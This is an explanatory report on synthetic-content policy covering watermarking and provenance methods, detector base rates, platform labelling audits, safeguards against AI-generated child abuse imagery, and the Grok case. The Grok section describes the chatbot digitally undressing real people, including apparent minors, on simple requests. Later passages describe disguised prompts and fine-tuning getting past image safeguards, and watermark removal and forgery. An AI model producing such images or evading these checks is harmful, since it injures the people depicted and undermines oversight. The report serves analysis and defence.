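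The results came out on 11 December 2025, a date given in Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The forum announced 11 grantees, who had received more than $5 million between them, or at least $455,000 each on average. It had chosen them from over 100 proposals in several calls, on biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as on "AI Agent Evaluation and Synthetic Content". The titles in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* indicate these subjects:

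| Grantee | Subject of the project |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents |
| California Institute of Technology | Detection of biological threats that mimic proteins |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated attacks on models to find biosecurity risks |
| FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in large language models |
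| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for experiments designed with AI |
| Morgan State University | Human performance in cybersecurity with and without AI |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people, apparently with industrial control systems |
| SecureBio | Agents' ability to carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer |
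| University of Toronto | Sanctions as a means of regulating groups of agents |

Five of the titles are about agents, and most of the others are about biology or cybersecurity. None mentions synthetic media, deepfakes, watermarks or the origin of content.

Researchers want readers to know what they work on, so a project to benchmark watermarks would very likely have the word in its title. None of the titles does, so probably none of the 11 grantees focused mainly on authenticating synthetic media. But titles don't list every experiment, and a project on overseeing agents might include a way to mark what each agent produces. The call mentioned "behavioral fingerprinting" of agents as one approach to authentication.

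The titles also do not explain the choice. The fund may have received few proposals on synthetic media, or weak ones, or good ones that ranked low under its criteria. The forum gave only the total number of proposals, so it is unclear which of these happened. The fund had also told applicants that it might pass strong proposals to other philanthropists, so another donor may have paid for one on synthetic media.

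The fund arguably kept its promise if "synthetic content" is defined very broadly. According to NIST, it had pledged $1 million for "safeguards in the design, use, and evaluation of AI models", to reduce risks to security and public safety from what models produce. Faculty AI's attacks on models could fit that description, and perhaps FAR.AI's project could too. Text from a chatbot is literally synthetic content, so a model's instructions for making a pathogen would count. But this definition is much broader than the fraud, impersonation and sexual images that worried the members in San Francisco, and most AI safety research would count as research on synthetic content under it.

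The fund had made only one earlier round of grants, in April 2024, seven months before the pledge. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address "urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security, but it has not named synthetic media as one of those bottlenecks.

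## How well can people tell what AI has made?

Research on marking and detecting synthetic content went ahead whether or not the San Francisco pledges funded it, and AI companies have since built much of it into their products. In the best results covered here, a company's software recognises about 95% of unedited 300-word passages written by its own model. If someone replaces a quarter of the words with synonyms, it recognises fewer than 20%. The social media platforms where people see marked pictures often ignore the marks.

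A developer can put a watermark inside the content or attach a signed record to the file. If there is neither, the remaining option is a detector that looks for traces of AI in the content.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 400 tokens make about 300 English words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then picks one partly at random. Often several tokens would do equally well, such as "big" and "large". A watermark is a pattern in many of these small choices.

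The simplest version to follow is one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. Before the model picks a token, software uses the text so far to draw up a "green list", a selection from the vocabulary that looks random but that anybody with the right key can work out again.
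2. The software slightly raises the scores of the tokens on the green list, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would.
3. To check a text later, a detector works out the green list for each position again and counts how many tokens were on theirs.
4. The detector compares this count with what chance would produce.

The comparison is necessary because people also use green words by accident. If the green list covers half the vocabulary, roughly half the words in any human text will be green. The detector therefore calculates

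z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words (strictly, tokens) in the passage, γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and s is the number of green words in the passage. γT is the number of green words expected by chance. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually falls from that number by chance. z is the number of standard deviations by which s exceeds γT.

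An unmarked passage of 200 words with γ = 0.5 would contain 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If the detector counts 140, z is 40 / 7.07 = 5.66, and unmarked text would score that high less than once in 100 million passages.

Suppose somebody rewrites the passage and only 80 words keep their signal. Of those, 70% are green as before, which makes 56. Half of the other 120 are green by chance, which makes 60. The total is 116, and z falls to 2.26. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 80 passages, so a detector set to allow one false alarm in a hundred would narrowly miss this passage.

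A weak signal is easier to detect in a longer text. An 800-word text with the same share of green words as the rewritten passage, 58%, has a z of 4.53, which is twice the passage's z for four times the length. Short texts are therefore hard to judge, and according to the United Nations University, the EU's code of practice on marking excludes texts under 200 tokens.

The formula wrongly treats words as independent coin tosses. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) found that the scores of unmarked text did not fit the bell curve that the formula assumes, because word choice in real text correlates with the way the software assigns words to the green list. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reported that the test's actual false alarm rate was consistently higher than the theoretical rate. Part of the error would remain even if words were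 independent coin tosses. For 116 green words out of 200, the formula implies a 1.2% chance of a false alarm, but an exact calculation gives 1.4%. The remedy is to run the detector on many texts without a watermark and set the threshold from the results.

Raising the scores of green words also changes what the model tends to write. SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind watermark that Google and Anthropic use, can avoid this. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that in its usual setting, SynthID-Text leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and changes only the source of the randomness. The software draws several candidate tokens in the ordinary way, then uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each one a number. The candidates meet in a knockout tournament, in which the higher number wins. A detector with the same key recalculates the winners'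 numbers and averages them, and an unusually high average suggests that the text is watermarked.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the watermark to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves look just as random, but someone with a record of the game could later check them against pi.

Either way, a watermark works only where the model has more than one sensible token to choose from. There is only one after "2 + 2 =", and computer code and short factual answers have many such places.

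### How well text watermarks hold up

Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions once with the watermark and twice without it, so that the team could see how much two unmarked answers differ. The team set the detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of the unmarked answers.

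OpenAI published figures for its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026, also at a target of 1% false alarms. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives the results by length, and *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, adds results for edited text.

| Watermark and text | Recognised at 200 tokens | Recognised at 400 tokens |
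|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, answers by Gemma | 39% | 59% |
| SynthID-Text, answers by Llama | 39% | 56% |
| textGrain, psychology texts | about 80% | about 95% |
| textGrain, editing test, before any edits | | 92% |
| textGrain, 10% of words replaced by synonyms | | 66% |
| textGrain, 25% of words replaced by synonyms | | 17% |

OpenAI's textGrain may be a much better watermark than SynthID-Text, but the two sets of figures don't establish this. They come from different models and texts, and OpenAI tested its own product. Nemecek and colleagues also used the simplest detector for SynthID-Text, although a trained one exists. According to Rijo, OpenAI reported that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other watermarks it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no numbers. Existing benchmarks would not show which is better either, since Nemecek and colleagues found that they differ in text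 length, types of editing and how many false alarms they allow.

The drop to 17% is steeper than expected from the worked example, where z was still 2.26 after 120 of the 200 words had lost their signal. One likely reason is that the key also works on the preceding words, so changing one word spoils the signal in the next few as well. If a watermark uses the four preceding words, for example, changing a quarter of the words at random leaves the signal intact in only about 24% of all the words.

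Watermarks are harder to detect in code than in prose. Nemecek and colleagues gave the two models 364 programming problems and measured how well the detector separated watermarked from unwatermarked answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.55 and 0.57 on code, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 on prose. More than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of the prose. On code, it made no difference to Gemma's results, but Llama's share of correct programs fell from 63.8% to 60.7%.

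Watermarks also do not survive translation, as the Network's agenda had noted. But Anthropic pointed out that a translation by its model Claude carries its own watermark, because Claude chooses every word. Claude's translation of a book written by a person would therefore test positive for a watermark.

The evidence on languages other than English is less detailed. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages, in which both the quality of marked text and the detection rate varied by language. Li Xiang, lead author of the textGrain paper, told 樊 that the method should in theory work in any language, but that developers would have to retune their English settings for Chinese, which has a different vocabulary and different statistical patterns. Chinese developers have plenty of text for this, but both tuning and testing for false alarms would be harder in a language with little written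 material online. No company with a watermark in use had published its results by language when Nemecek and colleagues wrote in September 2026.

Even a correct detection can mislead people about how much of a text is AI's work. A watermark indicates that a model chose many of the words, but Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited. If Claude only corrects the grammar, there will usually be too few changes to detect. A lot of ordinary writing falls between those two cases, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for text that a person wrote and a model then revised. Li made a similar point to 樊, saying that a watermark can prompt further checking but cannot show how much of a text AI produced.

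Watermarks can be forged as well as removed. Someone who could put a company's watermark on text its model never wrote could discredit a genuine document. With most watermarks, the detector needs the same secret key as the model, so a company that shared the key to let others check for the mark would also let them forge it. Nemecek and colleagues describe alternatives with a public key that lets anyone check for a mark but not make one. Until companies adopt something like that, they have a decent reason to keep their keys secret, and outsiders have to trust the company's results.

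### Signed metadata, with fingerprints as a backup

The main standard for signed metadata in pictures, video and sound comes from the industry coalition C2PA. An image generator that follows it writes a short record of which tool made the file and whether AI was involved. It then computes a hash of the file, a code that changes completely if anyone alters the file even slightly, and adds it to the record. It signs the record with a private key that only the generator's company holds.

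Anyone with suitable software can then check the file. The software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and uses the company's public key to confirm the signature. If somebody edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed entry that refers to the earlier ones, so the file carries its history.

This check has almost none of the uncertainty of a watermark. If the signature and the hash both match, the record comes from the signer and the file has not changed since it was signed. But a dishonest company could sign a false record, so the viewer's software also needs a list of signers to trust.

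The larger weakness is that a file can easily lose its provenance record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads and downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots among the causes, all of which can happen without any intent to deceive.

Fingerprints are one way to recover a lost record. Like a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint is a code that software computes from the file, but unlike hashes, fingerprints are similar when two pictures look alike. The company stores each picture's fingerprint in a database next to the signed record. When a copy turns up without its metadata, software finds the closest match to the copy's fingerprint in the database and retrieves the record. The Network's agenda calls this link a "soft binding".

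Fingerprint matching tolerates small changes, so a resized copy matches the original, as it should, but a copy in which somebody has changed one small, important detail, such as the name on a document, may match too. The method also depends on a company to maintain the database and a platform to check it. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) describes an equivalent method for text, which it calls logging.

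The other backup is a watermark in the picture. OpenAI has added Google's SynthID watermark to its images since May 2026, alongside C2PA metadata, and to supported audio since July. A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, while metadata can record much more about where the file came from. Google had marked over 20 billion items with SynthID by the time it let the public check pictures in its Gemini app, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.

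An image watermark's robustness is hard to express in one number. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, still called for a common benchmark that would measure detection, picture quality, robustness and the computing power required together. Without one, a developer can choose to report only the edits that its watermark withstands.

OpenAI's public checking tool looks for both signals in a picture and gives no result either way if it finds neither. That is the right approach, because the picture may be a photograph, an OpenAI image that has lost its signals, or an image made by another company's model.

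### Detectors that look for traces

The remaining kind of detector needs neither a mark nor help from the company that made the model. Developers usually train it to tell real content from AI-made content using many examples of each. It gives each new item a score, and its operator decides how high a score counts as AI-made. Some text detectors instead measure how predictable the words are to a language model. These tend to flag people who write in a second language, because their smaller vocabulary makes their sentences more predictable.

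These detectors are the only technique that could work when a model's developer doesn't mark its output, but their record is poor. OpenAI withdrew its own text detector in 2023 because of low accuracy, and none of the 16 deepfake detectors in the Australian study described earlier was reliable on real-world material. Nemecek and colleagues warn against judging watermarks by that record. A watermark detector looks for one particular signal, and its operator can set the rate of false alarms directly. The accuracy of a detector that looks for traces of AI generation is limited by how much AI content differs from human content, and that difference may shrink as models improve.

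Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the items it flags. Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 images, of which 500 are AI-made. Its detector catches 90% of the AI-made images and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It will flag 450 AI-made images and 475 of the 9,500 real ones, so more than half of the images it flags are real.

The detector in this example is still useful. Among the images it doesn't flag, only about one in 180 is AI-made, compared with one in 20 at the start. An editor could reasonably use it to decide which images to examine first, but not which to reject. If half of the 10,000 images were AI-made, the same detector would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, so each flag would be much more reliable. Users therefore learn little from an accuracy figure unless they know roughly how common AI-made content is in their material.

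False alarms matter more than missed cases here. If the newspaper sets a stricter threshold, so that the detector catches only 60% of the AI-made images but wrongly flags just one real image in 1,000, it gets 300 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones.

The same arithmetic applies to text watermarks. Imagine 10,000 essays of 400 tokens each, of which a model with textGrain wrote 500. At OpenAI's rates for unedited text, the detector flags 460 of those 500 and wrongly flags 95 essays by people. If users replace a quarter of the words in the model's essays with synonyms, the detector flags only 85 of them, but still flags 95 by people. Editing therefore hides most of the model's essays and also makes each remaining flag less trustworthy, because the share of flags that are correct falls from 83% to 47%. The detector's operator would have no easy way of noticing this drop.

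### Who can check, and what platforms show

A mark helps only if somebody looks for it. According to Rijo, OpenAI lets anyone use its tool for images and audio but restricts the textGrain detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because of the risk of errors. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a detection service for Claude's text but had not yet worked out the details.

That month Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, and WITNESS looked at 12 companies that make AI images, video or sound, and at TikTok, whose platform has such features. Seven of the 13 did not seem to have a public detection tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image from the company's own generator. A company's own images should be the easiest for it to detect, because it controls both the mark and the detector.

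There is also no shared tool for checking text. Each company has its own key, so someone with a suspicious text would have to ask each company in turn. If ten companies each had a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors were independent, a human-written text would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false match.

Most people will never use such a tool, so they depend on platforms to label AI content. In October 2025, Indicator tested whether platforms do this by publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with theirs.

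In a second audit in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that had not improved.

Much of this is due to incompatible formats, as IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explained. Meta's generator writes "made with AI" into a metadata field that IPTC maintains. OpenAI and Google put the same information into a C2PA record, but use different versions of the standard. Instagram seems to read the IPTC field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn does the reverse. Pinterest reads both but could not process Google's more complex records. LinkedIn recognised all the test files from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta, which would explain its 67%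 if each company's tools made a third of the files.

IPTC recommends that developers write the label in both places. It has an interest in the use of its own format, but the advice still seems sensible because it would take developers little work and platforms none. Nobody in these audits had tried to remove or disguise a mark, so platforms probably do worse with deceptive posts than they did in the audits.

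Advertisers often don't disclose AI use either. In *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, Rijo (2026) reported a count by the company Resemble AI of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. Resemble AI flagged one file in 11 as containing AI-made media, and only two of those 3,379 files disclosed it. The company has a commercial interest in such findings, and the base-rate problem applies to its flags too. At the 5% false-alarm rate from the newspaper example, more than half of the flags would be wrong. Even if half were wrong, fewer than one in 800 of the correctly flagged files disclosed AI use.

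### What labels do to trust

Patchy labelling affects how people should interpret pictures without a label. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 pictures on a platform are AI-made. If the platform labels 67 of them, as LinkedIn's and Pinterest's results suggest, then 33 of the 933 unlabelled pictures are AI-made, or 3.5%. At Instagram's rate, 86 of the 986 unlabelled pictures would be AI-made, or 8.7%. A user there who sees no label has learned almost nothing, since the chance was 10% to begin with. Many users probably don't reason this way, and may take a missing label as a sign that the picture is real.

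In experiments cited by NIST, flawed information about a picture's origin lowered trust even in content that was not deceptive. The audits suggest that this would happen very often in practice, because so many files lose part of their history before reaching the viewer. Viewers could therefore trust a genuine news photograph with a broken record less than one that never had a record.

It is hard to say how large either effect is on a real platform, where people scroll past a small label in a second or two and nobody has asked them to judge anything. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at the Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned that inconsistent and incomplete labels "may have unexpected consequences on online trust", IPTC reported. His warning is an informed expectation rather than a measurement, but it fits the experimental result.

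People have already dismissed real images as synthetic, which Indicator lists among the problems that better labelling of AI content would not solve. A detector could make this worse. In the newspaper example, the detector flagged 475 real pictures, and anyone who disliked what one of them showed could cite the flag as evidence that it was fake. Signed metadata from the camera would give the photographer evidence that the picture was real.

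Marks can also reduce users' trust in a company. Nemecek and colleagues wrote that when Anthropic announced Claude's text watermark in August 2026, thousands of people discussed it online within days, and the business press reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions. Users objected that the watermark would spoil the text, especially code, and could identify them. Some complained that they had no way to avoid it, while others called it useless because anyone could remove it.

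Anthropic had denied that the watermark affected quality or carried any information about users. Based on their own tests of SynthID-Text, Nemecek and colleagues think the company is largely right about quality. They argue that outsiders cannot tell whether the watermark identifies users, because a company could give each customer a separate key and check whose key matched a text, without putting anything extra into the text. They want accredited auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys, and they blame the backlash more on the lack of such checks than on public misunderstanding. Their argument about keys is persuasive, but some users may dislike having their text marked whatever an auditor finds.

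### Determined attackers and everyone else

Sceptics of marking have other arguments besides the 17% figure from OpenAI's test. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that anyone who can judge a text's quality and generate new versions of it can remove any watermark that preserves quality. Under those assumptions, better engineering may make removal harder but cannot make it impossible. People with bad intentions can also choose a tool that adds no marks.

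The Network's agenda also records the reply that marks still work on less sophisticated users. Anthropic adds that its mark probably survives light editing, and that a text is arguably no longer AI's work once somebody has replaced every word. The second point is a little too convenient, because a reworded scam or fake review does the same damage.

The usefulness of marks depends on how much deceptive content comes from people who don't remove them. Suppose 90 of every 100 deceptive posts keep their marks, and a platform labels 67% of the marked posts it receives. It will then label about 60 of the 100. A watermark that nobody could remove would raise this to at most 67, while labeling every marked post would raise it to 90. If only 20 posts in 100 kept their marks, the platform would label about 13. An unremovable watermark would again raise this to at most 67, but labeling every marked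 post would raise it only to 20. The case for spending money on more robust watermarks, rather than on getting platforms to read the marks they already receive, therefore depends on the share of deceptive posts that keep their marks, which is unknown.

One small clue is that a tool supposedly able to remove Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 bookmarks on the software site GitHub within a week. Plenty of people were therefore at least curious about removal, but nobody had published evidence that the tool worked, and most of the interest may have come from annoyed customers with nothing to hide.

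The share probably also varies widely from one harm to another. Much misleading content spreads through people who believe it or do not care, and they have no reason to tamper with a file. Organised fraudsters earn money from each victim, so they have reason to look for a generator that adds no marks. A bank that wants to know whether a caller's voice is real can learn little from a missing watermark, so it has to use detectors that look for traces of AI generation or check the caller's identity in some other way.

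## Can AI models be stopped from producing sexual abuse images?

Safeguards can only partly stop AI models from producing sexual abuse images. A company that runs an image model on its own servers has several chances to stop an abusive image, and it can fix a weakness in its safeguards for all users at once. If people can download the model, most of those chances disappear, and offenders can retrain their own copies.

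The Network's agenda treats sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent, separately from marking and detection. As NIST had pointed out, a label does not spare the victim humiliation. It may not stop blackmail either. Offenders use AI images to groom and blackmail children, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A threat to send a fake image to a child's classmates can work even if they would all know it was fake.

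Labels would be useful here only for showing police whether a picture depicts a child they need to find. The factsheet warns that the growing volume of AI images could make it harder to identify real victims. But offenders have strong reasons to avoid labels, so most of the prevention has to happen in the model or the service.

### How much there is

Some of the most detailed figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and works to have them removed. In 2025 it recorded 449,298 such images, of which 4,586 (1%) were AI-generated, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. The AI count includes only images realistic enough to pass for photographs. The IWF classed another 81 AI images as illegal but not photographic, a category that includes cartoons.

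The trend depends heavily on what is counted. The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a 14% rise in images and videos together. The foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, each of which can contain many images. The number of videos in 2024 comes from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

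| AI-generated material confirmed by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | about 7,000 (calculated) | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 (calculated) | 8,029 |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 |

If the figures calculated from the 14% rise are right, the IWF found about a third fewer AI images in 2025 than the year before, and videos account for the whole increase. Offenders may still have made just as many images, because the charity can count only what its analysts find or other people report. One large collection can therefore change a year's total, and images that offenders keep to themselves are never counted. Its analysts also noticed in 2025 that many AI images had lost their polished look and resembled ordinary, badly lit photographs, so some were probably counted as real.

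The AI material is also more severe on average. About 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe category under UK law. The IWF puts 23% of AI images in that category, compared with 15% of images made without AI. The British government's factsheet gives 33% and 23% for what seems to be the same comparison, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

British children can use a service called Report Remove to report sexual images of themselves. In the first six months of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

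### Five layers of defence

The agenda builds on measures that a coalition of companies and non-governmental groups proposed for training a model, deploying it and limiting the spread of its output. Developers and platforms can therefore act at five points.

The earliest point at which a developer can intervene is the training data, by comparing its images with lists of known abuse images and deleting the matches. This keeps real victims' pictures out of the model, which is worth doing in any case, but the lists contain only images that somebody has already found. A model trained on clean data can still produce abuse images, because it can combine things it learned separately. Removing adult sexual material as well reduces that risk, but makes the model worse at drawing the human body.

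Next, the service can check each request and refuse abusive ones before it generates an image. This works against blunt requests but fails more often against disguised ones, including the pairs of harmless-looking text and pictures that the agenda warns about. Editing a photograph of a real adult may be legal if the person agreed to it and abusive if they did not. Software cannot tell from the picture whether they agreed, so a cautious service has to refuse all requests to undress someone.

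Concept removal, which the agenda calls "concept erasing", changes the model itself. Its great advantage is that the change remains when the model is copied or shared. It is hard to tell, though, whether the model has lost an ability or only stopped responding to the usual words for it. A convincing test would use many phrasings and repeat them after further training for an unrelated purpose.

The second part of that test matters because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. The Network's agenda cites a warning from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that customising a model involves a trade-off with safety, and that the available remedies are immature and not foolproof. The agenda presents concept removal as promising but gives no failure rates for it, before or after further training, so developers can't tell from the agenda how much protection the method provides.

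A classifier can examine the model's image before the user sees it. The classifier doesn't rely on the wording of the request, so it can catch what the earlier check missed. However, it has to guess ages, and its developers cannot simply collect illegal images to train it on.

Layered checks help because a request has to get past all of them. Suppose a service receives 100,000 abusive requests, and its request check and its output check each miss 5%. If their errors are independent, 5,000 requests pass the first check and 250 images pass both. The real number would probably be higher, since a request worded to hide its purpose may well produce an image that is also hard to classify. Users can also try again. If one attempt in 400 succeeds, someone who tries 100 times has a 22% chance of getting at least one image, so the service also needs to detect repeated attempts and close the account.

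The last layer is distribution. The IWF puts realistic AI images on the same lists as photographs, and companies can use these lists to recognise copies and block web pages. The lists can't identify a newly generated image until somebody has found it and added it, and by then the victim may already have been harmed. In September 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, warned companies that they had only weeks left to act against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). Stronger rules on child abuse material followed in November (Ofcom, *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

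### Why downloadable models are the hardest case

The checks on requests and outputs are software separate from the model. Users cannot access them when the model runs on a company's own servers, but somebody who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. That person also has no account for the company to close. The only remaining safeguards are the choice of training data and any removal of concepts from the model, and further training can undo at least part of both.

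The UK government describes offenders who adapt ordinary AI models using abuse imagery, or adapt them to produce the likeness of a particular child, and sell the adapted models to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found one web page with links to adapted models of 128 named victims. The original developer cannot recall or repair the adapted copies.

Customers can also fine-tune some models that stay on a company's servers, and the agenda calls for research on both kinds. Hosted models seem much less worrying, because the company can still check what they produce after fine-tuning.

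The British government has no technical way to remove the adapted models, so it has turned to criminal law. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence is aimed at people who adapt models for this purpose, and the government has said it will not criminalise AI developers. The offence had not come into force by August 2026.

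### The legal obstacle to testing

Developers can test whether a request check refuses a prompt without generating anything illegal. To learn what the model would do if that check failed, they would have to let it respond, and generating an abuse image would be a crime. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explained that developers in Britain could be liable for creating or possessing such images even during a safety test. NIST had described a similar problem in the United States. Testers can use legal substitutes, such as nudity in images of adults, but they then have to infer how the model would respond to requests for child sexual abuse images.

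The British government proposed a way round this in November 2025. Under the plan, described in its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, set out amendments that also covered extreme pornography and intimate images of people who had not consented.

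Parliament passed the measure, and the relevant sections took effect on 29 June 2026. They let the minister write regulations that can protect authorised testers from prosecution, but they do not themselves authorise anyone to test. The regulations may set conditions, charge fees, allow the minister to withdraw an authorisation, and punish breaches with fines. The minister must consult the Scottish government or Northern Ireland's Department of Justice before making some provisions.

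No regulations under this power were known by early December 2026, so authorised testing under the new scheme had probably not begun. Participation will be voluntary for companies. The Internet Watch Foundation points out that no British law requires them to test a model before release or to share the results.

A British authorisation also would not protect a tester in another country, which is a problem for a network whose members test models jointly. Laws differ even within the EU, where AI-generated child abuse images are not yet illegal in every member state, according to the IWF.

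### Grok

None of the difficulties with downloadable models applied to Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI developed and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok digitally undress real people, including children, by giving it a photograph and a simple text request.

The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 2% seemed to show people aged 18 or younger. The researchers relied on a Google model to judge age, and minimal attire is a much wider category than illegal images.

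*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a higher-profile figure of "at least 23,000" child abuse images, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. That is five times the number of AI images that the IWF confirmed in all of 2025. Either the IWF sees only a small part of what exists, or the campaigners counted images that IWF analysts would not have classed as criminal, and both are quite likely.

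Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 15 January X announced that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed the measures but continued its investigation. They do not seem to have been enough, because Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Requests that mention the lack of consent are among the easiest abusive requests to recognise. The dates of Reuters' tests are unclear, so the results cannot show how Grok behaved by the autumn.

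The other documented change restricted who can see pornography on X. Ofcom found that some users could see it without verifying their age, and in October it reported that X had changed its systems to prevent this. The change protects children from seeing pornography, but it does not protect the people whose photographs Grok alters.

Ofcom could investigate how the platform X dealt with illegal images. But on 3 February it decided that xAI, the company that made the model producing them, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks regulation. Parliament has since made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, and has given ministers power to regulate illegal AI-generated material more widely, the law firm Wiggin reports.

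In the EU, large platforms must already assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports did not mention Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle doubts that new rules, such as the EU's ban on nudification apps, are a better answer than enforcing the old ones. The Grok case supports that view up to a point, since X was already required to assess this risk and apparently left it out. But enforcement has been slow. Ofcom moved to the decision stage only in October, and the European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December, almost a year after the images appeared.

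## What became of the synthetic content work?

The Network seems to have dropped synthetic content after publishing its research agenda on the subject in July 2025. No known later statement mentions it. As far as public records show, members also never published the shared principles they had hoped to present in Paris. Most of the visible work since then has come from individual governments and the EU, which have passed laws on AI-generated content and funded some research.

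### The principles meant for Paris

The members left San Francisco with two texts to finish: an agenda of open research questions and a set of principles for good practice. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch, these practices should improve the security, reliability, privacy, transparency and accessibility of generative AI. The members would work towards a common view, "which we hope to share" at the Paris summit in February 2025.

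The European Commission argued at the time that best practices could help companies and others agree on an approach while the technical methods were still changing. That seems right, because people can agree that a watermark shouldn't reveal who made a picture before they know which watermark is best.

In Paris, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published a report on testing, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The Network's members had put questions to language models in ten languages and tested one model's hacking skills. The report does not cover pictures, video or the marking of AI content. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote about the summit and mentioned the Network's meeting there, but did not mention any principles.

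The summit issued its own declaration, which had 62 signatories. According to Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, it mentioned the integrity of information but committed nobody to concrete measures. Fortune (2025) reported that two Network members, the United States and the United Kingdom, did not sign it, so it could hardly have replaced the Network's principles.

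Some of the draft principles may have ended up in the agenda. The agenda calls the security, reliability, privacy and accessibility of transparency techniques essential, which are four of the five qualities from San Francisco. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources and the Canadian government both published its glossary, and several entries read more like instructions than definitions. "Reliability" means ensuring that techniques survive harmless edits, identify where content came from and keep up with the state of the art. "Accessibility" means giving people with few resources the chance to benefit too. The drafters could well have reused a text that the members had not finished, though no source confirms this.

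If so, the principles lost most of their force when they became a glossary entry. The entry contains no recommendations for companies and doesn't specify which edits a watermark should survive or how often.

### The Network's later statements

| Date | Publication | Subject | Synthetic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Report on the second joint test | Languages and cybersecurity | Not mentioned |
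| July 2025 | Research agenda | Synthetic content | The whole document |
| July 2025 | Results of the third joint test | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Not one of the subjects tested |
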